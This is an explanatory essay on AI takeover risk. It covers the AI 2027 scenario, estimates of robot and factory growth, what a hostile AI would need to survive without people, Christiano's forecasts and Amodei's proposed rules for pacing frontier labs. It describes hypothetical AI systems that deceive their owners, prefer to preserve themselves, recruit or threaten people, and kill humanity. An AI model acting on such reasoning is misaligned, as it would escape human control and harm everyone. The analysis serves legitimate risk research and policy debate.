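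In this story, the AI becomes dangerous in a data centre, before diffusion plays any part. Diffusion is essential afterwards, because the AI needs several years of factory building before it can do without people. Factories, robots and weapons spread quickly at that stage because the AI, which already outwits its owners, encourages their spread.

In the "slowdown" ending, the government merges the leading projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a type of model that reasons in text people can read, and catch the misalignment. The company then builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that obeys a small committee of company leaders and officials. This avoids an AI takeover but leaves a handful of people with nearly all the power, an outcome Davidson considers more likely than everyone losing control.

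The title makes the forecast look more precise than it was. The authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They first explained this in a footnote and later moved the explanation to the foreword. In December 2025 they released a new forecasting model that put full automation of programming about three years later than their earlier model.

Some of the scenario's early predictions have proved accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the scenario, but the point is fair. This is only weak evidence for the ending, which depends on many further events. If five more steps each had a 70 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen only 17 percent of the time. That figure illustrates how much to trust one detailed story about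 takeover, not the overall risk, since takeover could also happen in other ways.

### How fast robots could multiply

The second half of the story depends on how quickly an economy could fill with robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate this in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They expect physical production to take off in three stages, after AI research does.

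First, AI directs human workers. A warehouse worker with a headset could repair a machine while an AI system explained each step. Davidson and Hadshar guess that more productive workers would double physical output, better-run companies would triple it, and people moving from desk jobs to manual ones would double it again. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold, which they think could take a few years.

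In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robots and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with present technology and AI doing all the thinking, the number of robots could double about once a year. The third stage, in which tiny machines assemble things from very small parts, is far more speculative.

They expect all this to be slower than progress in software for two reasons. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, whereas robot technology probably takes one to four years. Robots also take longer to build a factory than AI takes to improve a program.

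Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used a different method and also got a doubling time of about a year. He used data on what each American industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. This agreement makes the arithmetic somewhat more credible. But both estimates assume an economy in which AI can already do all the mental work, so they don't show that such an economy is near.

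Robot production currently grows much more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average. The supply of precision gears for robot joints would cap humanoid robot production at about 500,000 a year, 30 times current output. Reaching that cap would take about five doublings, or 15 years at today's average pace and five years at one doubling a year. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the cap, but output can't grow much faster than it does now until someone builds new factories.

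A robot army is therefore hard to hide and would take years to build. That gives people a warning only if they see the factories as a threat. In *AI 2027*, people see the factories as economic growth, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without incident.

### How much of the economy a hostile AI would need

Researchers who agree that the danger starts in laboratories disagree about how much of the physical economy an AI system would have to control before it could take over. Slow adoption by industry would protect people even from a very capable AI if the system needed to control most of that economy first. But if it needed very little, a takeover could happen while nearly every factory still ran as it does today.

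One reason to think an AI would need a lot of automation before it could survive without people is that it runs on electricity, and power stations need fuel, repairs and operators. If everyone died tomorrow, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI would stop with them. An AI with the goal of surviving would have to wait until machines could do this work before killing everyone, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

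The AI would need electricity immediately, while replacing its chips would be a longer-term problem. A hypothetical system with 10,000 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, would need 15 megawatts, which one small power station can supply. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty ones interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, equivalent to about 6 percent of the chips failing in a year. At that rate, more than half of the 10,000 chips would still work after ten years. But the AI would eventually need new ones, and making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries, an industry it could not run with a few captured robots.

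The opposing argument is that an AI system could get people to do its physical work, as rulers always have. A dictator controls an army because soldiers obey. An AI system could persuade some people that its plans were good for them. It could pay others with money it had earned or stolen, and they might never learn who their employer was. The hackers who robbed Binance got in by posing as recruiters. An AI system could also threaten people, for instance by claiming to have a biological weapon.

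Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, made a historical version of this argument in 2020. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital with the help of tens of thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to fight. His conquest shows that a small force can defeat a large state by exploiting its divisions. It is less clear that an AI could do the same. Smallpox helped Cortés by killing many of the defenders, and his allies could meet him and bargain in person. People who learned that they were working for a hostile AI might also stop, and a government could cut the power to the AI's data centre if it knew which one to target.

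Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two kinds of takeover. An AI that rules people can have them keep the power stations running, so it needs their obedience but very little automated industry. To survive after killing everyone, it would need nearly all of an industrial economy to run without people. The spread of AI into factories and power grids therefore matters most for the risk of human extinction. It matters less for the risk that humans permanently lose control, but still somewhat, because an economy already controlled by software gives a hostile AI more to command and threaten.

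The reassuring argument makes the questionable assumption that a dangerous AI would try to preserve itself. Amodei notes that agents in the Hugging Face attack sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. That doesn't show that the whole group would sacrifice itself, but a system that pursued a narrow goal without regard for its own survival would have no reason to wait for robots. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but it would end human control only if people couldn't get the computers back.

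### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Paul Christiano's earlier scenario required an economy already run by AI, but his recent warnings don't. Opening the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hopes governments will act to lower it.

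In an interview later that month, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. These results are strong evidence of ability in a field where a computer can check the answer. That skill may not carry over to running a factory or deceiving a government, where feedback is slower and less certain. Christiano thinks people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. His percentages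 are an expert's judgements, and other specialists disagree with them. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University told ABC News that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood justifies.

Christiano also wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep the algorithms secret. Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and had enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a laboratory paused because its newest model looked dangerous, a thief could carry on with the same model. He thinks better security would take at least several months and perhaps a year, and admits that few people share his view.

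### Proposals to slow the laboratories down

People who expect the danger to start in laboratories want governments to control the pace of AI research more than how widely businesses use the results. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not request an immediate slowdown, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which would make it possible to slow down later.

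Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November 2026, rejects a general pause as neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes instead that Congress write five rules into law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them as follows:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a leading model or to use it internally
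- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block training as well as release
- outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees
- a wait before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one
- limits on capability that a company can pass only once its safety and security have kept up.

The first rule directly addresses METR's objection because it applies before any customer has the model. The fourth targets recursive self-improvement, and Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. As a hypothetical example of its effect, suppose a model needs 180 days to develop its successor, each generation works twice as fast as the last, and all useful research stops during the wait.

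| Wait before each new model starts work | Time for six generations |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 14 days | 14 months |
| 60 days | 23 months |
| 90 days | 29 months |

The wait hardly matters for the first generation, which already takes half a year. The sixth would need less than six days of research, so a 60-day wait would make it take more than ten times as long. The rule therefore has a large effect only if research accelerates. It would delay research less than the table suggests, because older models could keep working. A company might also describe research as safety work, which the wait allows, when it also made models more capable, and the evaluators inside the laboratory would have to notice that it did.

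Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it calls an experiment. It has also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations might lead to dangerous AI, which makes the total delay 12 weeks. He had earlier compared the laboratories to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop rather than just slow down. Amodei defends the short wait by arguing that rivals are often only a few months behind, so a company that waits alone for long loses its influence. He wants a law for the same reason.

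Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new leading models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause slows their spread, but the company can still use the models for its own research after the 14 days.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are using regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that testing and audits are fixed costs, which a big laboratory can afford and a start-up can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

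The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei's would, because a start-up with $20 million can't train frontier models anyway. It is stronger when made on behalf of second-rank laboratories that are trying to catch up. A legally required wait would delay Anthropic but also stop rivals from overtaking it in the meantime, so the company's interests and its stated fears both give it reason to support one.

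In September, Sacks had instead suggested that the laboratories were free to slow down on their own, and that liability for harm should keep them careful without a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability works for accidents like the deletion of a customer's database, because the company survives to pay and other companies learn what carelessness costs. It is a poor deterrent to a catastrophe that would cause far more damage than the company could pay for, or after which no court could hear the case.

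By early December, Congress had passed none of this. Sacks also objected that such rules don't suit the many small, customised models that businesses are adopting. Those models make up much of AI's spread through the economy, and Amodei's plan would mostly not cover them. Even if Congress adopted all five rules, utilities would not have to report which models they depended on.
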